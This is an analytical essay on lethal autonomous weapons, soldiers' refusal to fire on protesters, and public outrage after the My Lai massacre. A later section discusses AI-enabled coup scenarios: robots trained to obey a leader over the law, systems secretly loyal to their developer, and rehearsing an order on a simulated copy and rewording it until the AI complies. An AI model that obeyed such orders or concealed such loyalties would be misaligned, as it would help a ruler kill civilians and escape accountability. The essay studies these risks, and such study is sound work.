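Arkin himself heavily qualifies his case. In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he describes his laboratory's work as baby steps and says it has tested its prototype only in simulation. He wants robots to work alongside soldiers in narrow situations, and sees them as more suitable for wars between states than for fighting insurgents. He supports a moratorium until they meet international standards and is not averse to a ban.

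He also makes a more ambitious claim, that if robots come to obey the law better than soldiers, armies may have a moral duty to use them. He points out that Human Rights Watch has itself asserted such a duty for precision-guided munitions in cities. Article 36's *War criminality* (2022) reports that some opponents of regulation go further and say prohibiting autonomous weapons would be morally counterproductive. (Article 36 is a campaign group that wants to prohibit such weapons if they target people directly or escape meaningful human control.) But the duty he describes would apply only to machines that do save lives, so it is no reason to field one that only might.

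### Real soldiers and imaginary machines

Heller accuses the critics of comparing machines with an imaginary soldier who sees the world accurately, reasons well, sets his anger aside and reliably does what he means to do. He cites decades of psychological research showing that real people notice what confirms their suspicions, overrate their own judgment and rely on stereotypes. Combat makes all of this worse. Training people in statistical reasoning has had some success, but mainly on simple tasks. Heller thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the laws of war better than soldiers ever have.

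Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that he makes the same mistake in reverse by comparing flawed human beings with an ideal machine. Elke Schwarz is a political theorist, Neil Renic teaches ethics, and both belong to a committee that campaigns for control of robotic weapons. They argue that critics need not believe that soldiers are mostly good, only that a person understands what it means to kill someone.

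They trace some of Heller's evidence on machine vision to companies that sell it. One figure, 94.78 percent accuracy in recognising objects, came from Malong Technologies. Another, "nearly 95%", came from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels. Even a genuine 95 percent is hard to interpret without knowing what kinds of mistake make up the other 5 percent. In a market of 1,000 unarmed people, a scanner that wrongly flagged 5 percent of them would pick out 50. A mall guard would then search their bags, whereas an autonomous weapon might open fire.

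Technical objections like this may not last. Schwarz and Renic concede that better data and hardware will probably fix some of the faults, and Heller's prediction was about future machines. But Schwarz and Renic are right that nobody should take those improvements for granted. A fair test would compare how many civilians the same army killed on the same kind of mission with and without autonomous weapons. Neither side has such a test to cite, so Heller can show that soldiers are bad at obeying the law, but not that machines would be better.

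### The freedom not to shoot

Shany and Shereshevsky avoid this quarrel by assuming that Heller's prediction comes true. They object even to a machine that complied perfectly with the law, because it would fire at everyone it lawfully could, while a soldier may choose not to. An army that now uses only some of the force the law allows would then always use all of it.

Shany and Shereshevsky take their cases from Walzer, who collected stories of soldiers refusing to shoot enemies he called "naked soldiers". These enemies were bathing, smoking, enjoying the sun or holding up their trousers. They had not surrendered and were not wounded, so killing them would have been legal. Walzer thinks the refusals matter because the soldiers recognised the enemy as a fellow creature whose life was worth as much as their own. Shany and Shereshevsky also quote the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who says that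 robots lack "the ability to do otherwise: not to shoot the target".

But mercy towards a combatant can get other people killed. Heller retells another of Walzer's cases, from Anzio in Italy during the Second World War. British soldiers spotted a German so taken with the fine spring day that he had not noticed he was in plain view. After some debate, they decided to scare him away. Their sergeant said they should have killed him, because he would now tell his friends exactly where their trenches were. Heller adds that the man might have gone on to execute prisoners, and that if enough soldiers spared their enemies, their side would lose, which would be welcome if they were the aggressors but a disaster if they were defending their country.

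The sergeant had a point, but it does not refute Leveringhaus, who accepts that pity would be wrong towards, say, a militia on its way to commit a massacre. Leveringhaus wants someone at the weapon who can tell when pity is right and when it is wrong. Heller also cites figures from Vietnam suggesting that about 90 percent of soldiers shoot at the enemy in combat, and infers that mercy is too rare to matter. But soldiers' behaviour in a firefight is weak evidence of what they do when they come across a man taking a bath.

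Shany and Shereshevsky also argue that as long as a person controls the weapon, the person it targets can hope to be spared, and that this hope is part of human dignity. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whom Heller quotes, asks whether a terror bombing is any less cruel because the commander of the aircraft might in principle be merciful. Surely it is no less cruel for the people being bombed. The argument from hope has some force when enemies can see each other, but very little in most of modern war.

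The weakest step, though, is the assumption that a machine will use all the force the law allows, because its owners can program it to use less. Shany and Shereshevsky themselves say that the choice to hold back belongs to the chain of command as well as the individual soldier, and a general could make that choice before the weapon leaves its base.

He might even forbid it to fire on any lone enemy who is undressed, bathing or unarmed. That rule would spare Orwell's man and every other half-dressed soldier, including those who would otherwise have met someone less scrupulous than Orwell. If the aim is to spare as many such people as possible, the rule could do better than human mercy.

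Shany and Shereshevsky admit that a machine like this would weaken their case, but they doubt that states have much incentive to build one. If engineers instead made a machine that imitated soldiers, it might copy their vengefulness along with their restraint. An enemy who learned the machine's rule could also take off his shirt, leave his rifle with a friend and walk past to look at the defences. And a list of exceptions covers only what its writers thought of, and they probably would not have thought of the soldier holding up his trousers.

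Their deeper objection is that even this mercy would follow a script somebody wrote in advance, so nobody would be choosing at the moment of the attack. They insist that a soldier's reason for not firing need not be good and can even be a whim. But a machine that spared one lawful target in ten at random would also leave the outcome open and give every target some hope. If that machine would not satisfy them, and presumably it would not, then they value having a person make the decision rather than having an open outcome.

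That is a respectable moral view, but anyone who does not already hold it will want to know how many deaths it would justify. Shany and Shereshevsky do not give a number. They accept that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh their objection, which puts them closer to Arkin than they first appear.

The same emphasis on choice explains why they are more tolerant of decision-support systems. An officer who defers to the software has chosen to defer, and could have refused. They are willing to assume that officers defer a great deal, although the research they cite is mixed. In one experiment, members of the public trusted a person more than an AI system when both were highly trained, but trusted the AI system more when both were poorly trained. Schwarz and Renic cite a report on an American targeting system with which a person can approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one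 every 45 seconds. The officer could formally refuse every target, but nobody has time to use that freedom at such a pace, so few people will be spared because of it.

### Killing by system

So far the argument has mostly compared one soldier with one machine. In an earlier article, *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) object that the worst killing in history has often been organised and unemotional. Arkin's robots would be free of rage, but rage does not drive an extermination policy. One of their examples is the Nazi genocide, which they place at the extreme end of a range that also includes more ordinary wars, and they are careful not to equate autonomous weapons with it.

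During the Vietnam War, Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary and a former Ford executive, believed that enough data would make the war controllable. The army measured its progress by counting enemy dead, which gave units a reason to kill more people and to take less care over whether they were the enemy. Many soldiers regarded anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes as a potential enemy. Wayne Smith, an American medic, later called the body count "a real incentivizing of death". Arkin's list of the causes of war crimes also includes pressure for a high body count. A robot would not feel that pressure, but an army that wanted a high body count could still use robots to get it.

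Renic and Schwarz use three processes that the psychologist Herbert Kelman described in 1973 to explain how ordinary people take part in such killing. Two of them, authorisation by superiors and dehumanisation of the victims, also appear in Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard's account of moral disengagement. The other, routinisation, breaks the work into procedures, so people focus on the details of the task and have fewer occasions to ask what it is for.

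Renic and Schwarz see all three in the American drone programme. The government first justified it as a way to kill confirmed terrorists at the highest level, but the standard loosened as strikes became routine. Barack Obama later said the machinery "started becoming too easy", and that he had to remind everyone involved that this was not target practice. An intelligence source said analysts would stop using a target's name and call him a "selector".

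They expect autonomous weapons to make each process worse, because officers will defer to a system that seems cleverer than they are, supervising it will become routine, and the software will treat a human being as a pattern in data that passes a threshold or doesn't.

This is a good answer to the claim that removing anger removes atrocity. It is a weaker argument for keeping soldiers, because human beings carried out every one of these campaigns, and their capacity for compassion did not stop the body count. An army that wanted to avoid another Vietnam would do better to abolish the quota than to insist that humans fire the weapons.

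A soldier can make exceptions. If he has orders to treat everyone in black clothes as an enemy, he may notice that the person in front of him is somebody's grandmother. A machine with the same definition will apply it to her as well. But if the definition is a good one, the machine will still apply it the morning after an ambush, when a soldier may not. Whether to replace the soldier therefore depends partly on whether one trusts the people who write the rules more than the people who carry them out.

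### Who carries the burden of killing

If killing injures soldiers, that is a reason to let a machine do it. The philosopher Erich Riesen argues that sparing soldiers this burden is a benefit in its own right. Cappuccio and colleagues, whom Renic and Schwarz quote, suggest that autonomous weapons could protect military personnel from moral injury even if the software cannot solve complex ethical puzzles.

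The philosopher Bradley Strawser has argued that it is wrong to order someone to run a potentially lethal risk that is not necessary for the good he is trying to do. Strawser used this principle to defend remote warfare, but it extends naturally to harm to a soldier's conscience. If a machine could carry out a justified killing equally well, it seems cruel to make a twenty-year-old do it and live with the memory.

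It is uncertain how much psychological harm autonomous weapons would spare soldiers. Arkin reports that psychiatric cases made up a third of Israeli casualties in the 1973 war with Egypt and Syria, twice the number of dead. But such figures do not separate harm caused by guilt from harm caused by terror and exhaustion, and remotely piloted drones already protect their operators from most of the terror. Autonomous weapons would also relieve people of the act of killing, and nobody knows how much of the harm comes from that.

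Replacing soldiers with robots may also harm the character of the soldiers who remain. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026), which builds on Renic and Schwarz, warns of "moral deskilling", meaning that people who no longer make moral decisions become worse at making them. This matters most if robots fight alongside soldiers, as Arkin proposes. An army would still need people to search houses and guard prisoners, and they would do that work with less practice in restraint.

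Heller doubts that the burden of killing disappears. People still program and activate autonomous weapons, and he sees no reason to think they wouldn't understand the gravity of what they are doing. They may not react as strongly as a soldier who kills at close range, but he calls this a difference of degree. They might even feel a special burden because the weapon is so powerful.

It is certainly possible to feel guilt from a long way off. Claude Eatherly, an American pilot, played a relatively minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima, and suffered immense guilt and became a psychiatric patient. But Eatherly knew what had happened to the city. An engineer whose code runs in thousands of weapons may never learn whom they killed, and if she does, she can tell herself that a hundred other people worked on them. (Whether anyone can then fairly blame her is a separate problem, which lawyers call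 the responsibility gap.)

Heller sees an advantage in making the decision earlier. He would replace control during the attack with what the engineer M.L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification", in which people check beforehand that the target is lawful and that the weapon can do the job. They would have time to think and would not be under fire. These conditions are excellent for following the law but poor for mercy, because the people checking know those who will be killed only as a category.

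Supporters of autonomous weapons therefore cannot claim both that the weapons spare people the moral weight of killing and that this weight still restrains anyone. If programmers and commanders feel that weight strongly enough to hold back, the weapons have moved the injury to different, and perhaps fewer, people rather than preventing it.

The person supervising the machine may be the worst off, because he can suffer moral injury without having fired. Renic and Schwarz point out that a supervisor may have only seconds to judge an attack, with little idea of why the system chose its target. He could see afterwards on his screen that the dead were a family, and feel as guilty as if he had fired. A soldier's reluctance can save a life because he can hold his fire, but a supervisor might feel the same reluctance and have no time to act on it.

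## When many soldiers refuse, and what a robotic force would change

A president who wants to clear a crowd from the square outside his palace cannot do it alone. He gives the order to a general, who passes it to colonels and captains, and several hundred soldiers have to aim at people and fire. Drivers have to bring the soldiers there, and clerks have to issue the ammunition. The president can manage if one of these people refuses, but not if most of them do.

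Nearly all the evidence on mass refusal comes from cases where rulers faced protests at home. We can infer little from it about whether soldiers would refuse to massacre foreigners, with whom they may share no language or relatives.

### How armies refuse

Open disobedience is dangerous. *Staying Quartered* (Pion-Berlin, Esparza and Grisham, 2014) reports that when Bolivia's army put down protests in 2003, at least one frontline soldier was shot for refusing orders. A safer option for commanders is to keep the army in its barracks. *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) gives South Korea in 1960 and East Germany in 1989 as examples. Some armies go a little further and show that they side with the protesters. In Tunisia in early 2011, smiling troops climbed out of their armoured vehicles to be photographed with demonstrators.

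Deliberate delay is harder to detect than open refusal. A convoy may take a longer route, or a colonel may ask for the order in writing and then pretend his radio isn't working. Because nobody has openly refused, delay is safer for the soldiers and almost impossible for researchers to count.

Desertion often comes too late. In Syria in 2011, many soldiers deserted, but only after President Assad's elite units had attacked the protesters.

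### How often they refuse

Croissant and colleagues found 40 crises between 1946 and 2014 in which a mostly peaceful mass movement demanded that an authoritarian ruler step down, the police had failed to contain it, and the ruler needed the army. They classified each crisis by the army's first reaction.

| What the army did first | Crises | Ruler gone within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the protesters | 19 | 12 |
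| Withheld its support from the ruler | 15 | 13 |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 |

So armies used force against the crowd in almost half of these crises. That is a poor record for a safeguard, but it probably understates the effect of soldiers' unwillingness to fire. A ruler who is sure that his troops will refuse may negotiate or resign before the crisis gets this far, and the count leaves out such cases.

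An army can also attack protesters at first and later turn against the government. Croissant and colleagues list Mali's army in 1991 among those that attacked protesters, but Neu (2018) describes how it then arrested the president. Its refusal brought down the government but came too late to protect the people its soldiers had already attacked.

Twelve of the 19 rulers whose armies attacked the protesters lost power anyway (last column), most often because their own allies turned on them. After the Polish army and police bloodily suppressed a shipyard workers' uprising in 1970, for example, the other members of the Politburo pushed out the party leader, Władysław Gomułka. An obedient force, whether of soldiers or robots, may not be enough to save a ruler, but it can still kill a great many people before he loses power.

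### Conscience, self-interest and sect

Pion-Berlin and colleagues studied why armies refuse by comparing seven that disobeyed a president's order to suppress a mass uprising (in Serbia, Argentina, Georgia, Ukraine, Ecuador, Tunisia and Egypt) with three that obeyed (in Bolivia, Iran and Bahrain). All ten crises took place between 2000 and 2011. For each army, they searched news reports, legal documents and scholarship for five possible reasons to refuse.

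All seven disobedient armies thought crowd control was not a proper job for soldiers, and all seven had at least some complaint about money or equipment. Serbian soldiers, for instance, resented the police's large pay rises. Six armies said they owed a duty to the people or the nation rather than the government. Four had no legal authority to act against the protesters. In three countries the forces were so divided that loyal units backed down for fear of fighting other units. Pion-Berlin and colleagues found none of these five conditions in the three armies that obeyed.

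Ten cases are too few to show which of the five reasons made the difference, because the reasons tend to occur together. Pion-Berlin and colleagues admit that they cannot say whether all five are necessary. An army's statements about its duty are also weak evidence of conscience. As Pion-Berlin and colleagues acknowledge, a general who expects the president to lose has reason to stay in barracks and profess his love of the people to win the next government's favor. *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?*, Peace Science Digest's summary of research by Christoph Dworschak, likewise links security forces' decision to "bandwagon" with an uprising to their view of who is likely to win.

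Egypt's army had another reason to be careful in 2011. It received $1.3 billion a year from the United States and would not have wanted to risk losing it.

The people in the square are equally safe whether the army stays away out of decency or greed, but the motive affects whether it will stay away next time. A ruler can raise his soldiers' pay or find a different foreign patron more easily than he can change what they think of shooting unarmed people.

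He can, however, choose soldiers who feel little for the people they face. Bahrain has a Sunni royal family and a mostly Shia population, and its rulers have filled the army with Sunnis, including many from abroad. In 2011 the army helped to crush an uprising by mainly Shia protesters and showed no serious divisions. Croissant and colleagues found that 17 of their 40 rulers had selected their military leaders for ethnic, regional or similar loyalties, and that 11 of these 17 armies attacked the protesters, compared with eight of the other 23.

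The difference between soldiers and protesters can be regional rather than religious or ethnic. South Korea is one of the most ethnically uniform countries in the world. In May 1980, its ruler, Chun Doo-hwan, sent troops from his home province in the south-east to suppress protests in Kwangju, in the south-west, and hundreds of people died in the clashes.

China's army did not need such a division. It had no history of large-scale human rights abuses when its tanks moved into Beijing in June 1989, and there were scattered reports of soldiers being friendly with demonstrators. But no intact unit changed sides, and soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed people in and around Tiananmen Square.

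### Do conscripts hold back?

Many activists believe conscripts are less willing to shoot, because a government that drafts young men from every neighbourhood may have to send them against their own neighbours. Yassine Ayari, a Tunisian activist, said of his country's soldiers in 2011, "They are there just for a year, it is not their job."

Algeria offers some support for this. Its army killed hundreds of people when it put down riots in 1988. In 2019, when huge peaceful crowds demanded the departure of President Abdelaziz Bouteflika, the army pushed him out, and soldiers did not fire on the protesters who stayed in the streets for another year. Of the 2,235 serving and former members of the Algerian military who answered an online survey during those protests, 73.5 percent expected the military to refuse an order to repress the protesters, and 10.5 percent expected it to obey.

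Some respondents first read a reminder of a popular chant that the army and the people are brothers. The reminder made conscripts about 10 percentage points more likely to expect restraint, but volunteers about 8 points less likely. Officers expected less restraint after reading that the opposition wanted democratic control of the armed forces, which threatened their influence. These answers are soldiers' guesses about what the military would do, not records of what they did, and the respondents were recruited through Facebook advertisements, so they may not be typical. Still, the answers suggest that fellow feeling and self-interest both influenced soldiers' expectations, but in different ranks.

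In *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*, Cebul and Grewal (2022) report an online experiment run during the same Algerian protests. They found that respondents who were reminded that the army consisted largely of conscripts expected less repression and said they were more willing to demonstrate. They also found that, across countries from 1945 to 2013, conscription roughly doubled the likelihood that a peaceful mass campaign would begin in a given year, and that security forces defected more often in countries with conscription.

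The activists may be too optimistic. Margulies and Johnson (2025), in *Divided loyalty*, examined more than 36,000 days of protest in 168 countries between 1997 and 2015, recording whether soldiers came and what they did. They found no evidence that conscript armies were less likely to use violence, and governments with conscripts were more likely to send soldiers against protests. They found only weak evidence that armies that drew in a larger share of the population were a little less violent.

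Margulies and Johnson studied days of protest, and an ordinary one may not threaten anyone's hold on power, whereas Cebul and Grewal counted whole campaigns, some of which ended with the army abandoning the ruler. But Margulies and Johnson tested the activists' belief more directly, and other evidence supports their finding. Two of the three obedient armies that Pion-Berlin and colleagues studied had conscripts. Croissant and colleagues found that a protest movement's breadth and similarity to the army did little to predict the army's response. Broad movements that resembled the army faced 19 of the 21 armies that abandoned or overthrew the ruler, but also 15 of the 19 that attacked. Conscription seems to embolden protesters, perhaps more than the army's likely response justifies.

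Staying peaceful may help protesters more. In the Algerian survey, respondents who saw the protests as entirely non-violent were about 10 points more likely to expect restraint, and senior officers who saw them that way were about 35 points more likely. *Disaggregating Defection*, a study of disloyalty in security forces, also finds that peaceful campaigns are more likely than violent ones to cause large shifts in loyalty, but only of certain kinds.

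### An army that obeys one person

Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could end rulers' dependence on other people. Today even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to govern and workers to produce wealth. If machines could do all these jobs, a ruler could use systems loyal only to him in place of people who might refuse.

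They think this could happen in the army without anybody planning a coup at first. A government under threat from a rival rushes to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. Their designers train them to follow both the law and the leader, but do not make clear which comes first. Later he gives an illegal order, and the robots carry it out.

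He would not have to replace the whole army. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. (The report also considers machines that are secretly loyal to their developer and machines that hackers have seized. In those cases the head of state might be the victim.)

Davidson gave a milder version in a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In it, a president with robotic forces ignores one legal limit after another. When people protest, he orders drones to clear the streets, probably without shooting everyone, and it becomes obvious that nobody can stop him. Davidson thinks today's soldiers would give an American president little help with this, because they are strongly committed to the constitution and expect their comrades to be too.

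Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote in April 2025 that their scenarios required AI much more capable than any that then existed. A state that runs without officials or workers would need such AI, but a massacre requires far less. A crude sentry gun could cover a square after curfew. It would be of little use for searching houses or governing a city, and people would still have to transport, load and repair it. They could also refuse, although a mechanic who charges a drone's batteries in the morning may not know where it will fly in the afternoon.

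Generals could also still refuse, if orders continued to pass through them. Several of the refusals that Pion-Berlin and colleagues describe were decisions by an army's leaders, not mutinies by its privates. But those leaders hesitate partly because they fear that discipline will collapse if they order their men to fire. A general commanding robots instead of soldiers would not have that fear, and could not tell the president that his men would refuse. If the president could also command the robots directly, he could bypass the generals.

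Replacing soldiers with robots would remove selfish reasons for refusing orders as well as conscientious ones. A robot has no complaints about pay, no fear of a future trial and no relatives in the crowd. Bahrain's rulers recruited abroad to get soldiers with few ties to the people they might have to shoot, and robots would offer any ruler the same advantage.

A good argument on the other side is that robots would not stage coups of their own. Croissant and colleagues found that coups during mass protests usually led to more authoritarian rule. Even when armies only withdrew their support and a democratic transition followed, they gained significant privileges in half the countries. In Mali, according to Neu, 17 officers ran the council that controlled the transition, without civilian input on how the country would become democratic. Robots that reliably obeyed an elected government would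 not demand a share of power, and they would have no sectarian loyalties of their own.

That exchange could be good for a country whose government will never order a massacre, but the government that buys the robots cannot know who will command them in twenty years.

### A hundred soldiers and a hundred copies

Human soldiers differ from one another, whereas robots may all run the same software. For example, if a ruler orders 100 army units to fire on a crowd, and each unit independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 0.003 percent.

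If 100 robots replaced the units, all running copies of one program and responding to the order alike, the chance that at least one refuses would fall to 10 percent. But if one refused, they all would.

Whether human soldiers are the better protection depends on how many refusals it takes to save the crowd. The average number of refusals is ten in both cases, and one refusal does not stop a massacre if the other 99 units open fire.

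| Refusals needed to stop the massacre | Chance with 100 independent units | Chance with 100 identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.997% | 10% |
| 10 | 55% | 10% |
| 15 | 7% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 50 | Practically zero | 10% |

On these assumptions, the copies are the better protection if it takes 15 or more refusals to prevent a massacre. It might well take more than 90, since ten obedient units could be enough to massacre a crowd. Davidson makes a similar point about coups. When his interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that a coup would be harder if the AI systems were as diverse as people, Davidson answered that 10 percent being loyal to the plotters could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing.

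Above all, the example omits the way refusal spreads from one soldier to another. A captain who hears that the next battalion has gone back to barracks learns that refusing is possible, and that he may have to fight his own side if he carries on. In Ukraine in 2004 and Georgia in 2003, units that had been ready to defend the government retreated for similar reasons. Davidson cites the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers in a coup act mainly on what they expect other soldiers to do, because everybody wants to be on the winning side. Ten refusals in the morning could therefore become 95 by evening. Among independent soldiers, a few will almost always refuse early and encourage others to follow, but nine times out of ten none of the identical copies will refuse.

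But obedience spreads in the same way. A unit that hears others firing may conclude the ruler is winning. The ruler can also send his most loyal troops first and punish the first soldiers who refuse. Real units also aren't independent, since they share training, grievances and sometimes a religion. In 2011, Bahrain's army behaved much more like 100 copies of one unit than like 100 independent units.

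The 10 percent is arbitrary as well, particularly for the robots. Engineers might train them to refuse every such order, or a ruler might have that training removed. He could also test the order on one copy in a simulation and reword it until the copy agrees. Forethought warns that military leaders could use AI to help write justifications that other AI systems would accept. A ruler cannot rehearse a massacre with human battalions without a serious risk that somebody will talk, so he has to give the order without knowing whether they will obey. If they refuse, he will probably lose power, which gives him a strong reason not to give the order.

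## How fear of public outrage restrains armies

A commander whose troops will obey any order may still decide against a killing because he fears what will happen if the public finds out. This fear protects people only under several conditions. The public has to learn of the killing and who was responsible. Enough people have to condemn it, and their anger has to lead to consequences such as a prison sentence, a ruined career or lost support for the war. Other commanders then have to expect the same treatment and change what they do.

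### A chain of five links

The strength of the deterrent is roughly the product of the chances that each link holds, so a single weak link can ruin it. The following chances are purely illustrative.

| Link | Chance that it holds if the earlier ones did | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| The killing becomes known | 40% | 40% |
| People learn who was responsible | 75% | 30% |
| The public condemns it | 50% | 15% |
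| Someone is punished, or a policy suffers | 40% | 6% |
| Other commanders take this risk into account | 50% | 3% |

A commander who orders a massacre then has a 6 percent chance of causing trouble for himself or his government. If only half of all commanders consider this risk, it deters about as much as a 3 percent risk that all of them took seriously. Identifying the culprit every time would raise this effective risk from 3 percent to only 4 percent, while exposing twice as many killings would raise it to 6 percent.

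The calculation is rough because the links affect one another. A commander who fears severe punishment has more reason to hide the bodies. If exposed killings were twice as likely to be punished but half as many came to light, the deterrent would be no stronger. Deterrence also depends on the size of the penalty and on how likely commanders think punishment is, which they may greatly overestimate just after a famous scandal.

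### The massacre at My Lai

On 14 March 1968 a booby trap in South Vietnam's Quang Ngai province killed a popular sergeant in Charlie Company, an American infantry unit. The next evening, after a memorial service, Captain Ernest Medina told his men that they would attack the hamlet of My Lai in the morning and would find only the enemy there. He ordered them to burn the houses, kill the livestock and poison the wells. Linder, in *An Introduction to the My Lai Courts-Martial*, reports that some soldiers thought Medina had ordered them to kill everybody, which he denied.

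Nobody in My Lai resisted. The soldiers shot some villagers where they found them and herded others together. They killed 20 to 50 people on a trail and another 70 to 80 in a drainage ditch, where Lieutenant William Calley gave the orders. Nearly all the dead were old men, women and children. Soldiers also raped women. Some men refused to take part, including the machine gunner Robert Maples, who testified that Calley had asked him to fire into the ditch. Estimates of the dead range from at least 175 to about 500. The lowest figure comes from the army's Peers inquiry, which based it only on American testimony, according to Digital History's *Summary of Peers Report*.

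Hugh Thompson was flying low over the hamlet in a helicopter with two crewmen, Larry Colburn and Glenn Andreotta, when he saw soldiers shooting children at close range. He landed, put himself between the soldiers and a group of villagers, and told his crew to open fire on the Americans if they shot at the civilians. He had nine people flown out, five of them children. Then he complained to his superiors. Eckhardt (2000), in *My Lai*, credits the crew's protests with getting headquarters to order a ceasefire. (William Eckhardt was the chief prosecutor in the My Lai cases.)

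The army announced a victory at My Lai with 128 enemy dead. Gray and Martin (2008), two Australian social scientists who studied the massacre as a struggle over outrage, note that the troops had captured only three weapons, which suggested that most of the dead were civilians. Major General Samuel Koster, the division commander, cancelled an order to send Charlie Company back to count the bodies. Colonel Oran Henderson, who commanded the brigade that had done the killing, led the investigation. By his own account, he gathered 30 to 40 soldiers, complimented them on the operation and asked them as a group whether they had seen any atrocities. They said no, and he reported that 20 civilians had died by accident.

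A Vietnamese district chief passed on an allegation that Americans had killed more than 400 people, and enemy leaflets put the figure at 500. Henderson dismissed such claims as propaganda. Medina advised one of his soldiers, Michael Bernhardt, not to write to his congressman. The Peers inquiry later found that people at every level of command from company to division had helped conceal the killings. Many people therefore knew about the massacre within weeks, but the American public did not.

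Ron Ridenhour, a soldier who had not been at My Lai, heard about the massacre from five men who had been there. After leaving the army, he described what they had told him in a careful letter, which he sent to 30 political and military leaders in March 1969. Most ignored it, but a few members of Congress pressed for an investigation, and in September the army charged Calley with murder. Seymour Hersh, a young journalist, picked up the story. *Life* and *Look* magazines turned it down, so a small news agency offered it to 50 newspaper editors, and many printed it on 13 November 1969, twenty months after the massacre. Ronald Haeberle, an army photographer who had been there, then released colour pictures he had taken with his own camera. Paul Meadlo, who had shot villagers alongside Calley, admitted it on national television.

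The army had already charged Calley when Hersh's story appeared, so Eckhardt argues that the press neither exposed the massacre nor forced the government to act. But the investigation had been secret, so the public could not be outraged by it, and the army set up the Peers inquiry into the cover-up only after the newspapers had caused an uproar.

The story came out partly by luck. In *Not Just Following Orders*, a history of soldiers who reported atrocities in Vietnam, Levesque (2014) finds that most witnesses took no part in the atrocities but only a small fraction reported them. He also argues that American editors and journalists showed little interest in war crimes while they still accepted the war's aims. Coverage became more critical after the Tet Offensive, a wave of communist attacks in early 1968. If Ridenhour had written his letter three years earlier, he might have found nobody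 willing to print the story.

### One conviction and an angry public

The army decided to prosecute 25 officers and men, but few came to trial. Many of the killers had left the army, and the Supreme Court had ruled that military courts could not try former soldiers. A jury took 57 minutes to acquit Medina, who admitted months later that he had lied about the number of civilians killed. Another jury acquitted Henderson. Koster lost rank, but the army dropped the charges against him.

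Only Calley was convicted. In March 1971 a jury of six officers found him guilty of murdering 22 people and sentenced him to life imprisonment. Within days President Nixon had him moved from prison to house arrest, and by the end of 1974 he was free.

Many Americans had been resigned to the massacre. In an early Harris poll for Time, 65 percent said that "incidents such as this are bound to happen in a war", and only 22 percent clearly expressed moral repugnance. The 65 percent were not necessarily indifferent, since people can think murders inevitable and still want them punished. After the verdict, pollsters asked about Calley himself. The archive Famous Trials reproduces their questions, shortened here.

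| Poll, April 1971 | Question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|
| For President Nixon, 1 April, 1,090 adults | Do you agree with the decision that found Calley guilty and gave him a life sentence? | Disagree 78%, agree 7% |
| For President Nixon, 5–6 April, 973 adults | Should Nixon free Calley, substantially reduce his sentence or uphold it? | Free him 51%, reduce 28%, uphold 9% |
| Gallup for *Newsweek*, 522 adults | Do you approve of the finding that Calley is guilty of premeditated murder? If not, why not? | Disapprove because others share responsibility 56%, because it was not a crime 15%; approve 11% |
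| Harris, 1,600 adults | Do you agree with the court-martial that found Calley guilty? | Disagree 65%, agree 24% |

The wording probably explains some of the differences. The first poll combined the verdict with the life sentence, so anyone who thought Calley was guilty but the sentence was too harsh had a reason to disagree. Harris asked only about the verdict and found less opposition.

Only 15 percent of Gallup's respondents rejected the verdict because they saw no crime. Another 56 percent wanted others to share the blame, and 11 percent approved of the verdict. Most people in these two groups, which make up two-thirds of the sample, presumably thought somebody had done wrong. *The My Lai Verdict at 45* (Rothman, 2016) describes how the conviction dismayed both supporters and opponents of the war. Some supporters thought the army had sent Calley to kill and should not punish him for it.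 Many opponents wanted to put the whole system on trial. John Kerry, later secretary of state, said at a protest that the country could not try Calley for something that "generals and Presidents" had encouraged him to do.

Because people could not agree on whom to blame, their anger helped Calley, the one man a court had convicted. Nixon had polls showing that half the country wanted Calley free, and hardly anyone was demanding that he stay in prison for life. A politician could reasonably have concluded that letting a war criminal off was safer than punishing him.

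The My Lai massacre may have had worse consequences for public support for the war than for the killers. According to Linder, a Harris poll two weeks after the verdict found for the first time that a majority of Americans opposed the war. But the timing does not prove that My Lai was the cause, because mounting American casualties had been reducing support since 1967.

### Did soldiers become more careful?

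Some soldiers said they became more careful after word about Calley got out. Jimmy White, a 20-year-old just back from a month in combat, told a reporter for Time's *The Clamor Over Calley* in 1971 that everybody was watching much more closely what they shot. Soldiers in Vietnam also joked in graffiti about the new risk of court-martial. One wrote that before shooting, a man must check the enemy's identity card, pull down his trousers to make sure he is an adult male, and find ten witnesses for the court-martial.

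Other soldiers described a weaker effect. Lieutenant Tom Schmitz, who served in the same division as Calley, had felt the pressure of My Lai since he arrived but did not feel restricted by it. Lieutenant Ralph Driggers said his men were inclined to shoot first and ask questions later, and that although it was his job to stop them, "things have happened a lot of times".

A few remarks to a magazine don't show whether fewer civilians died. But White's remark is interesting because he was responding to Calley's case when most Americans rejected the verdict. Even a conviction that the public considers unfair can restrain a soldier who believes he could be next.

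The army also used My Lai to teach soldiers how to behave. Eckhardt reports that just before the Gulf War of 1991, Major General Ronald Griffith told his brigade commanders, "No My Lais in this Division – Do you hear me!" This is good evidence that Griffith remembered the scandal more than twenty years later and expected his officers to remember it too. It is weaker evidence of restraint, because he may have wanted to prevent massacres or only to avoid bad publicity.

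### How officials reduce outrage

Gray and Martin argue that exposing an atrocity does not automatically cause outrage, because those responsible work to prevent it. They identify five methods, all of which they find at My Lai: covering up the act, devaluing the victims, reinterpreting what happened, setting up investigations that give an appearance of justice, and intimidating or bribing people who might talk.

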